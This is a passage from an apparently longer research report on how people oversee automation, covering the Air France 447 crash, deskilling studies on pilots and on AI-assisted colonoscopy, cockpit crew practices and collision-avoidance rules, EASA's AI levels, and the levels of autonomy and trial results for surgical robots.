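Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the readings briefly disagreed. The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, describes how this disconnected the autopilot and put the aircraft into *alternate law*, a mode in which the flight computers give less protection against dangerous manoeuvres. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) notes that the captain had left two copilots at the controls.

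The copilots knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they had trouble understanding the situation it left them in. They did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, destabilising an aircraft that could still fly. It climbed and then stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

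The crew's inputs caused the stall, but other people had decided much of the equipment and training the crew had to rely on. Airbus and Air France had recognised deficiencies in the probes before the flight. The European regulator had analysed earlier icing events and confirmed how severe the failure was, but decided against making new probes mandatory. The BEA also found that the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The stall warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and could return when the pilots lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

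An earlier warning might have saved Herzberg, but Flight 447's crew had one and still crashed. Neither accident shows how often takeovers fail, because investigators study the takeovers that end badly. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice and flown on safely.

### Which skills fade in pilots

Bainbridge expected operators' skills to fade from disuse. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 airline pilots, who flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised.

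The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without a map display, were unsure which navigation step came next, or did not recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. Physical skills learned over thousands of hours seem to fade less than the habit of keeping a mental picture of the flight.

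The study was small and did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show how their skills changed. Hand-flying skills may fade too. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that pilots with less recent practice flew manual approaches less precisely.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In colonoscopy, a doctor's unaided skill can be measured on real patients. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and removes them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

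Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

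| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. If the doctors did lose some ability, they may mostly have become worse at finding smaller or less dangerous growths.

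The mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for people on the waiting list, and the centres performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the patients. Age alone is unlikely to explain the decline. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to produce the whole decline, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59.

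The AI-assisted examinations give a stronger reason for doubt. Randomised trials suggest that AI raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points, yet in this study the rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced. The later rates, with and without AI, could both have been lower because the patients had changed, or because doctors now searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Knowing how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel might have helped, but the researchers did not record it.

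Some of the decline could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it was initially highest, 39.7%, and fell less at the two centres that started lowest. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and have called for randomised trials.

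Even if the decline was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted effort from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Troya and colleagues found in an experiment that doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marks might carry that habit into examinations without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient whether the cause is habit or lost skill, but changing a habit could be quicker than relearning a skill.

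### Did the decline appear elsewhere?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

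| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. This is evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but only limited evidence against the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may reverse once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian outcome measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, where a decline might be easiest to detect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval included a fall of about five percentage points.

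A Japanese study came closer to the Polish arrangement, with AI in half of one hospital's examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 matched patients over three years and found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. But doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found more large adenomas without AI, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The study did not assign patients at random, however, so the rooms without AI may instead have received more patients with serious disease.

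*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning with AI, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Together with the two later studies, that evidence supports the concern that doctors who regularly use AI may perform worse without it more strongly than the claim that experienced doctors permanently lose their skill.

### Skills that people never learn

An experienced doctor's decline can be measured against their earlier record, but a trainee who has always used AI has no record of working without it. High detection rates during training could therefore hide a weakness that appears only when the AI is unavailable.

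The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but the adjusted results show no detectable lasting gain after it was removed. Some performed very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss in skill.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They found that doctors who had trained with AI later had better quality measures in their independent work than doctors who had trained without it. But the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI improved trainees'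 detection while they used it, and identified their unaided performance after training as the priority for future research.

Large gains from AI will make this harder to study. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, examined more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the devices and fell slightly elsewhere. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an accompanying editorial raised the question of whether trainees should have the devices at all, or only after a certain point. Withholding them protects a trainee's learning but makes missed adenomas somewhat more likely for the patients examined that day.

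### Warnings, practice and simulators

An earlier warning gives the person more time, if the machine can detect the problem. In Tempe, the system could have alerted the operator as soon as it began changing its classification of Herzberg. At 40 miles per hour, 5.6 seconds is about 100 metres of road. But a system that alerts the driver at every uncertainty will produce many false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore them. Warnings also do little for people who cannot interpret them, as the 54 seconds of stall warning on Flight 447 show.

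For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, so that they can find out whether their doctors are getting worse. No trial has yet tested whether scheduled work without AI preserves detection skill. The Polish centres had no such schedule, but nearly half of their examinations in the second period took place without AI. If the decline there was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. The earlier experiments in which people briefly took back a monitoring task don't show whether practice preserves skill, because they measured attention over less than two hours, too short a time for skill to fade.

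Simulators let people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the job, but what they learn depends on how the instructor presents the failure. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they already had to practise regularly. The pilots responded well and in similar ways when the emergencies were presented as usual, but less appropriately and with wide variation when they came unexpectedly. Predictable sessions had given them plenty of practice at carrying out the right action but little at recognising when they needed it. An instructor can easily correct this by not announcing which failure is coming, or when.

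## How pilots work with automation

An airliner's autopilot can fly most of a route, but two pilots direct it, check what it does and check each other. Airlines support them with procedures, repeated training and records of what goes wrong.

### Two pilots and an autopilot

One pilot, the *pilot flying*, controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other, the *pilot monitoring*, watches the path and the instruments, talks to air traffic control and reads the checklists. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles on alternate flights, so each regularly does the work they check on other flights.

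Before departure, the pilots enter and check the route in the *flight management system*, the computer that calculates the aircraft's path and speed. In flight, the pilot flying directs the autopilot by choosing *modes*. A mode determines which target the autopilot follows, such as a heading, a rate of climb or the programmed route.

Suppose a controller clears the aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back so that the controller can correct a misheard number. The pilot flying sets 8,000 on the autopilot's control panel, and the pilot monitoring checks it. The pilot flying selects a descent mode, and both look at a display that shows which mode is active. Some airlines require a *call-out*, in which one pilot says the new mode aloud and the other confirms it. Both then watch whether the aircraft descends as expected. If it doesn't, the pilot flying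 can select another mode, or press a button on the controls to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand.

Checklists help protect a busy crew against forgetting steps. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew crashed after taking off from Detroit without extending the flaps, which an airliner needs to fly at take-off speed.

Pilots have to keep directing the automation because plans change. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration by regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, found that only one flight in ten follows the plan the crew first entered.

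### Collaborators or monitors?

Pilots are both, depending on the phase of flight.

| Phase | What the automation usually does | What the pilots do | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Sets thrust and displays guidance | One steers by hand, the other calls out speeds | Skilled collaboration |
| Climb and descent | Flies towards the selected targets | Change targets and modes as instructions and weather change | Supervisory control |
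| Cruise | Holds the route, altitude and speed | Watch the systems, fuel and weather | Close to passive monitoring |
| Approach and landing | Flies the approach until a pilot disconnects it | Prepare the aircraft, check its path and usually land by hand | Skilled collaboration |

Most of a long flight is cruise, and the US DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes a shift from flying by hand to mostly monitoring systems. Pilots in cruise have the usual problems of monitoring, but they have recently flown the take-off and will soon have to land, while a plant operator may go months without comparable work.

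### Losing track of the mode

The same action can have different effects in different modes. On early Airbus A320s, one knob set either the angle of descent or the rate of descent. A pilot who meant to enter 3.3 degrees, which is about 800 feet a minute at a typical approach speed, would command 3,300 feet a minute in the other mode. Investigators considered this mistake a likely explanation for an Air Inter crash near Strasbourg in 1992, although they could not prove it.

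Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode errors in the 1990s. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they explained that advanced automation can change modes without a direct command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. Pilots therefore have to keep track of changes that neither of them made. In Sarter and Woods's simulator research, experienced pilots had gaps in their understanding of the automation, which mattered most in unusual, urgent situations. Some of the resulting *automation surprises* occurred when the system was working correctly for its current mode.

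A pilot can also know which mode is active but misjudge its consequences. In 2004, a Pinnacle Airlines crew climbed to 41,000 feet in vertical-speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb. If the engines lack the power to sustain that rate, the aircraft loses speed. The NTSB concluded that the crew's misuse of the mode left the aircraft critically low on energy before it crashed.

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. Sarter and Woods both belonged to the group, so its findings don't independently confirm theirs, although the accident reports came from other investigators. The group also used *line observations*, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights. When observers rated the use of automation in climb and descent as poor or marginal, mode use was a factor in more than 40% of those ratings.

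Some crews experienced mode confusion even when they made call-outs and cross-checks correctly. The crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what each mode would make the aircraft do, in more depth than procedures required. A call-out is more useful to a pilot who already has an expectation to compare it with. Several airlines reported that they had emphasised modes so much that they neglected the flight path itself.

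### When the other pilot says nothing

Cross-checking also fails if the pilot who sees a problem doesn't speak up. Communications of the ACM cites the 1977 Tenerife collision, the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which junior crew members were reluctant to challenge the KLM captain.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994) summarises a study of 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions were a cause or contributing factor. Investigators identified 302 errors. In 70 of these, one pilot failed to notice or challenge another's error. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the uncorrected error helped cause the accident in 53 of those 70 cases.

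These figures cannot show how often pilots catch each other's errors. The study included only flights that ended in an accident or, in one case, a serious incident, so it left out errors that a colleague corrected in time on other flights.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of normal flights. If captains and first officers had flown equally often in similar conditions, the rate of such accidents would have been at least four times as high with the captain flying as with the first officer flying. But captains may have flown the harder legs, and the NTSB drew no conclusion from this figure alone.

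The pattern of errors suggests why a captain's mistakes might go uncorrected. Of the 51 poor tactical decisions the study found, 28 went unchallenged, and 20 of those 28 were failures to act. A first officer who sees the captain do something wrong has an obvious moment to object, but one who sees the captain continue a bad approach may keep waiting, hoping the captain is about to abandon it. Objecting to a decision can also seem more like a challenge to the captain's authority than pointing out a missed switch.

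Inexperience may have made this harder. Of the 32 accidents with data, 53% involved a first officer in their first year in the position. In 11 of 15 accidents with data, the captain and first officer were on their first day together.

Doing a task also takes attention away from judging the situation. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a malfunctioning engine when they were flying than when the first officer was. This is a reason to have a second person who can assess the situation without also flying the aircraft.

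Ordinary experience can even teach pilots to accept a risk. The most common tactical error in the NTSB study was continuing an *unstabilised approach*, in which, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high for a normal landing. The line observations show what usually follows:

| After an unstabilised approach | Share |
|---|---|
| Landed within all limits | 87% |
| Landed safely but exceeded a limit, such as touching down slightly long | 10% |
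| Abandoned the approach and climbed away | 3% |

Nearly all the crews who abandoned the approach exceeded some limit while doing so. A pilot who judged only by their own flights could easily conclude that continuing was better. Feedback improves judgement only if it includes enough cases to reveal a rare danger, and no individual pilot sees that many.

### Training, reporting and observation

*Crew resource management* (CRM) trains crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. It covers dividing work, stating concerns and challenging a colleague. The FAA's 1993 guidance combined an introductory course with repeated practice and reinforcement during normal work, because attitudes tended to revert when training stopped.

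In *line-oriented flight training*, a full crew flies a realistic flight in a simulator and discusses it afterwards, without a pass or fail grade. The NTSB suggested instructing the pilot flying to make a deliberate mistake, because the pilot monitoring has nothing to challenge when the crew flies well. It also argued that new first officers should gain their first experience by doing the job under supervision, because watching from the cockpit was less effective.

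Confidential incident reports can reveal problems that a simulator designer might not think of. US pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses through a system that NASA runs. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that errors in programming and understanding the flight management system were the main input problem in the reports it reviewed. An airline can design a simulator exercise or a new procedure to address such a pattern, then observe crews on routine flights to see whether their behavior has changed.

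CRM training's contribution to safety is hard to isolate. The US congressional auditor, the GAO, examined 169 accidents at major airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilot performance was a partial cause of about 30%, and in at least a third of those the pilots had not applied CRM principles correctly. These figures show a common problem, but not how many accidents the training prevented. A joint US government and industry programme that started in 1998 later reported that the fatality rate fell by 83% from that year to 2007, but aircraft, procedures and training all changed during that time.

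### What accident counts leave out

Accident reports record pilots' mistakes but usually omit the problems they prevent. Observers found an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Some of these problems were minor. Crews also dealt with errors by controllers, mechanics and dispatchers, and with incorrect holding patterns in computer databases.

Investigators identified malfunctions as a factor in 15% of the accidents the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed, which is lower than the share of normal flights on which observers recorded a malfunction. This suggests that crews usually handle malfunctions well, although observers and investigators count them differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The group's report also identified manual handling errors in over 60% of the accidents, and in about a quarter pilots had been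 overconfident in the automation. An airline that looked only at these accident figures might decide to remove the pilot, but it would then lose the person who handles malfunctions.

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook and colleagues (2019) at NASA combined the 20% figure with worldwide flight and accident data for 2007 to 2016. They estimated that pilots managed malfunctions on about 157,000 flights for every accident attributed to human error.

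Many of those aircraft would have landed safely anyway, so this is not an estimate of accidents prevented. But even if only one malfunction in 1,000 would otherwise have caused an accident, pilots would have prevented 157 accidents for each one attributed to human error. The true fraction is unknown. Automation might have managed some of the malfunctions by itself, but neither accident reports nor line observations record what it would have done.

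### Qantas Flight 32

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group cites Qantas Flight 32 as an example of pilots managing a situation that checklists did not fully cover. On 4 November 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst minutes after take-off from Singapore with 469 people on board. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report, the debris damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems.

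The aircraft could still fly, so the captain entered a holding pattern near Singapore while the crew assessed the damage. The aircraft's monitoring system produced a long series of alerts and procedures, which took the crew about 50 minutes to work through. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew did not do this because they doubted that the fuel system was intact.

They then used a computer program to calculate whether they could stop on the runway. The first calculation gave no usable answer. After the crew revised overly cautious assumptions about the runway conditions, the program predicted that they would stop with about 100 metres to spare. The captain also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to the approach. When the autopilot disconnected repeatedly on the way down, he flew the rest by hand. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end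 of the runway, and nobody on board was hurt.

The computers helped throughout by organising the alerts, calculating the landing and keeping the damaged aircraft controllable. The pilots added an understanding of the whole situation, including reasons to doubt particular instructions. But people study this case because it ended well, and the crew was unusually strong because two extra captains were on board for a check flight, making five pilots in all.

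US Airways Flight 1549 shows a similar division of work between the pilots and the automation, but with a normal crew of two and only minutes to act. After birds disabled both engines in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River. The NTSB judged that this gave the best chance of survival. The aircraft's automatic protection against flying too slowly also helped.

### When pilots must obey the machine

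Pilots have to follow instructions from an airliner's *collision-avoidance system* even if a person tells them to do the opposite. The system exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their systems coordinate to issue instructions, called *resolution advisories*, for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone with some of his equipment out of service, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an advisory to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory, but the crew followed the controller, who didn't know about it. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended.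 They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction took priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. A controller who learns of an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over.

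Much of the case for obeying collision-avoidance advisories rests on coordination. If two crews independently chose to climb or descend at random, they would choose the same direction half the time. If both obey their advisories, the aircraft move apart. A pilot who reverses an advisory while the other crew obeys moves in the same direction as the other aircraft, so the override is wrong even if the original choice of direction was arbitrary. Even a pilot with better judgement cannot solve this problem unless the other crew knows about the change.

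It is also far worse to ignore a necessary advisory, which can be fatal, than to obey an unnecessary one, which usually means a brief change of altitude. The system updates its information about every second, faster than a controller's radar. The crew may have less than half a minute to act, which leaves no time to discuss whose judgement is better.

On most aircraft, pilots themselves fly the manoeuvre that the system chooses. They also have to watch for aircraft it cannot detect, such as those without a working transponder, the radio device on which the system depends.

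### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, so long flights would need fewer pilots. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed this proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It drew on earlier studies, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments, with rest periods of about two and a half hours.

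The researchers found no adequate replacement for the second pilot's cross-checks. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned. Software can check some predictable tasks, but a person who checks their own decision may repeat the reasoning that led to it.

The second pilot also notices if the first falls ill. More than half of sudden incapacitations cannot be predicted from medical examinations. In a simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. Sensors were less accurate. Software that looks for strange inputs may have nothing to detect in cruise, when pilots make none for long periods.

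When one pilot rests while the other flies, the resting pilot may not be ready to help immediately after being woken, because *sleep inertia*, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator experiment, which had few participants, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had been resting, but they reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest. Rutten and colleagues also noted that pilots flying alone felt bored throughout, and that they might need the toilet before the other pilot was fit to take over.

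The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots. They did not show that the proposal is dangerous, and manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems intended to support the lone pilot. EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. It plans to develop technology that monitors pilots and reduces their workload, and to test it first in flights with two pilots, which lets the agency gather evidence before a crew depends on the new systems.

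The pilots' federation IFALPA argues that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The outcome affects its members' jobs and the manufacturers' sales, so both sides have an interest in it. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, EASA does not foresee flights with a single pilot from take-off to landing in the next decade.

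### Cooperation and collaboration with AI

EASA classifies AI in aviation by its relationship with the person who uses it. At level 0, AI processes information but has no link to decisions, and at level 1 it assists a person. At level 2, it automatically makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At level 3, it can operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists two forms of level 2, cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps a person achieve their own goal, within an agreed division of tasks. In collaboration, the person and system work towards a shared goal and can adjust their plan and division of tasks as the situation changes. The system must therefore communicate about the situation as well as carry out commands.

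A conventional autopilot is not AI, but its relationship with the crew resembles cooperation more than collaboration, as EASA uses those terms. It holds the altitude a pilot selects and does not suggest a better one. Pilots can still be skilled collaborators in this report's sense, which concerns the human role, because they continuously do part of the task. EASA's sense of collaboration also requires more of the machine. That kind of collaboration could make mode confusion worse, since a system that can renegotiate who does what gives the pilot more changes to follow.

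EASA has begun turning this guidance into rules. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's first proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and it plans a second in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

### What other fields can borrow

The second pilot is the hardest part of the cockpit arrangement to copy in other settings. An article in *Communications of the ACM* recommends that an AI "co-pilot" work under human direction, with the person making the final decisions. A first officer works under a captain but can fly the aircraft alone and has a duty to object when something seems wrong. An AI assistant that only carries out requests does not provide that independent check, and neither does a junior clerk who must approve a machine's output but lacks the knowledge or authority to reject it.

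Hospitals and offices could more easily adopt the pilots' habit of predicting what the automation will do before it acts, but it may help them less. Pilots can see seconds later whether the aircraft does what they predicted. In the heart-sound study, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice could compare their answer only with that advice, and they did no better overall.

Incident reporting works in any field where people can recognise that something went wrong. When an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude, the deviation is recorded, and the crew and controller can see it. But a person wrongly refused a welfare payment may never appeal, and then the official who approved the refusal has nothing to report. To find such errors, a welfare office would have to follow up a sample of ordinary decisions, much as airlines observe ordinary flights.

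The collision-avoidance rule applies only where the machine has better information, there is no time to deliberate, and obeying a mistaken instruction does little harm. A judge who receives a risk score has time to consider it, and following a wrong score could deprive someone of their liberty.

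## How surgeons work with robots and AI guidance

The term "robotic surgery" covers both instruments that copy a surgeon's hand movements and machines that cut bone while the surgeon watches. The surgeon's job is very different in the two cases. AI guidance shows surgeons where they are in the body or where to cut, but they still do the cutting themselves.

### From the hand to the instrument

In *teleoperation*, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and a robot at the operating table repeats the movements inside the patient. The da Vinci, the main robot in chest surgery, works this way. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, the surgeon controls its every movement. The computer scales the movements, so a 3 cm hand movement might move the instrument 1 cm. A clutch disconnects the handles while the surgeon brings her hands back to a comfortable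 position. She sees the effect of each movement through a camera inside the patient and adjusts the next one.

The surgeon has this control only while the connection works. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian used a new console to remove part of a pig's gallbladder attachments after 18 minutes of practice. During the 32.5-minute robotic part of the operation, data from the robot at the table stalled for 3.7 minutes, and the team had to restart the software.

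In *shared control*, the surgeon moves the tool and the machine limits where it can go. Some robots for knee replacement hold a cutting tool on an arm that the surgeon guides by hand. Before the operation, the surgeon uses software to plan which bone to remove. During surgery, she touches points on the bone with a probe so that the computer can match the plan to the patient, a step called *registration*. The tool then moves freely inside the planned region, but the arm pushes back at the edge, so the surgeon feels the limit immediately. In a simple version, the force is *F* = *kd*, where *d* is how far the tool has gone past the boundary and *k* is the stiffness of this virtual wall. However, a 3 mm error in registration also shifts the wall 3 mm from where it should be.

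In *supervised autonomy*, the robot makes the movements and the surgeon watches, ready to stop it. The TSolution One, for example, mills bone for knee and hip replacements, following a plan made for the patient. The surgeon reviews the plan and then monitors the cutting. People did worst in these two roles in the experiments on oversight, although milling a bone does not require hours of watching.

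### Levels of surgical autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a similar scale, starting at level 1, to classify 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Cleared robots |
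|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Controls every movement | Counted at level 1 |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or limits movements | Keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task | Starts the task, watches and intervenes if needed | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries out the chosen one | Selects or approves a strategy | 3 |
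| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises it like a trainee surgeon | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | 0 |

The levels are inexact, and researchers sometimes assign the same type of robot to different ones. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0, while Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling TSolution One at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, puts autonomous bone milling at level 4. Level 3 fits the 2017 definitions better because a robot that carries out a plan the surgeon has approved is not making the medical decision.

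*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that considers separately how far a system generates options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. These four functions resemble the four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. The TSolution One surgical robot generates and executes a plan, while the surgeon selects the plan and monitors the result.

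Newer robots do more of the work themselves. Monogram's semi-autonomous knee-replacement robot received FDA clearance in March 2025, and the company began a clinical study of a fully autonomous version that July, according to Zimmer Biomet (2025), which was buying Monogram. "Semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" are the company's terms and do not correspond to particular levels of autonomy. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that determines the position, angle and depth of implants, then drills the holes and places the implants while tracking the patient's head. However, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, reports no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use.

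Regulators have relied heavily on the surgeon to make these robots safe. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots, although these included six of the seven above level 1. They note that the more autonomous robots limit risk by requiring the surgeon to decide which automated actions to carry out, and they doubt this will be enough at higher levels. Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the FDA issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 and planned a two-day workshop on autonomous and remote systems.

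### More precise cuts, similar patients

Trials show that shared control helps surgeons follow their plans more exactly. In 2006, Justin Cobb and colleagues published a randomised trial of the Acrobot, an early robot with force boundaries, in 27 patients who needed a partial knee replacement. The surgeons aligned every knee in the robot group to within 2 degrees of the plan, compared with 40% in the conventional group. Operations with the robot took longer.

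A later trial in Glasgow compared a robotic arm with conventional surgery in 139 patients. Stuart Bell and colleagues reported in 2016 that surgeons using the robot placed the thigh-bone part of the implant within 2 degrees of the target, seen from the front, in 70% of patients, compared with 28% for conventional surgery. But two years after surgery, the groups' pain and function scores were not significantly different overall.

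Greater precision helps patients only if the plan was right for them and the usual deviations from it were large enough to cause problems. Many patients do well after a conventional operation, which leaves little room for improvement. Trials of this size also cannot show whether precise placement makes implants last longer, because few implants fail in the first years.

A much larger trial tested supervised autonomy over a longer period. Young-Hoo Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned about 1,400 patients to knee replacement either with ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot, or with conventional methods. After an average of 13 years, they found no difference in function, complications or how long the implants lasted. One surgeon performed all the operations, so the result may not apply to less skilled surgeons, who might gain more from a robot.

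The ROLARR trial (2017) compared teleoperated robotic surgery with ordinary keyhole surgery in 471 patients with rectal cancer. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the keyhole operations, a difference that could have been due to chance.

These trials provide little evidence about whether people can oversee a capable machine. A teleoperated robot cannot operate alone, so its accuracy alone, *M*, is effectively zero, and synergy requires only that surgeons do better with the robot than without it. Even the ROBODOC trial had no group with an unsupervised robot, so it could not measure how many errors the surgeon prevented.

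### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Researchers have begun to test robots that perform longer parts of an operation on soft tissue, which moves and changes shape when touched. An earlier robot, STAR, stitched bowel in four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons.

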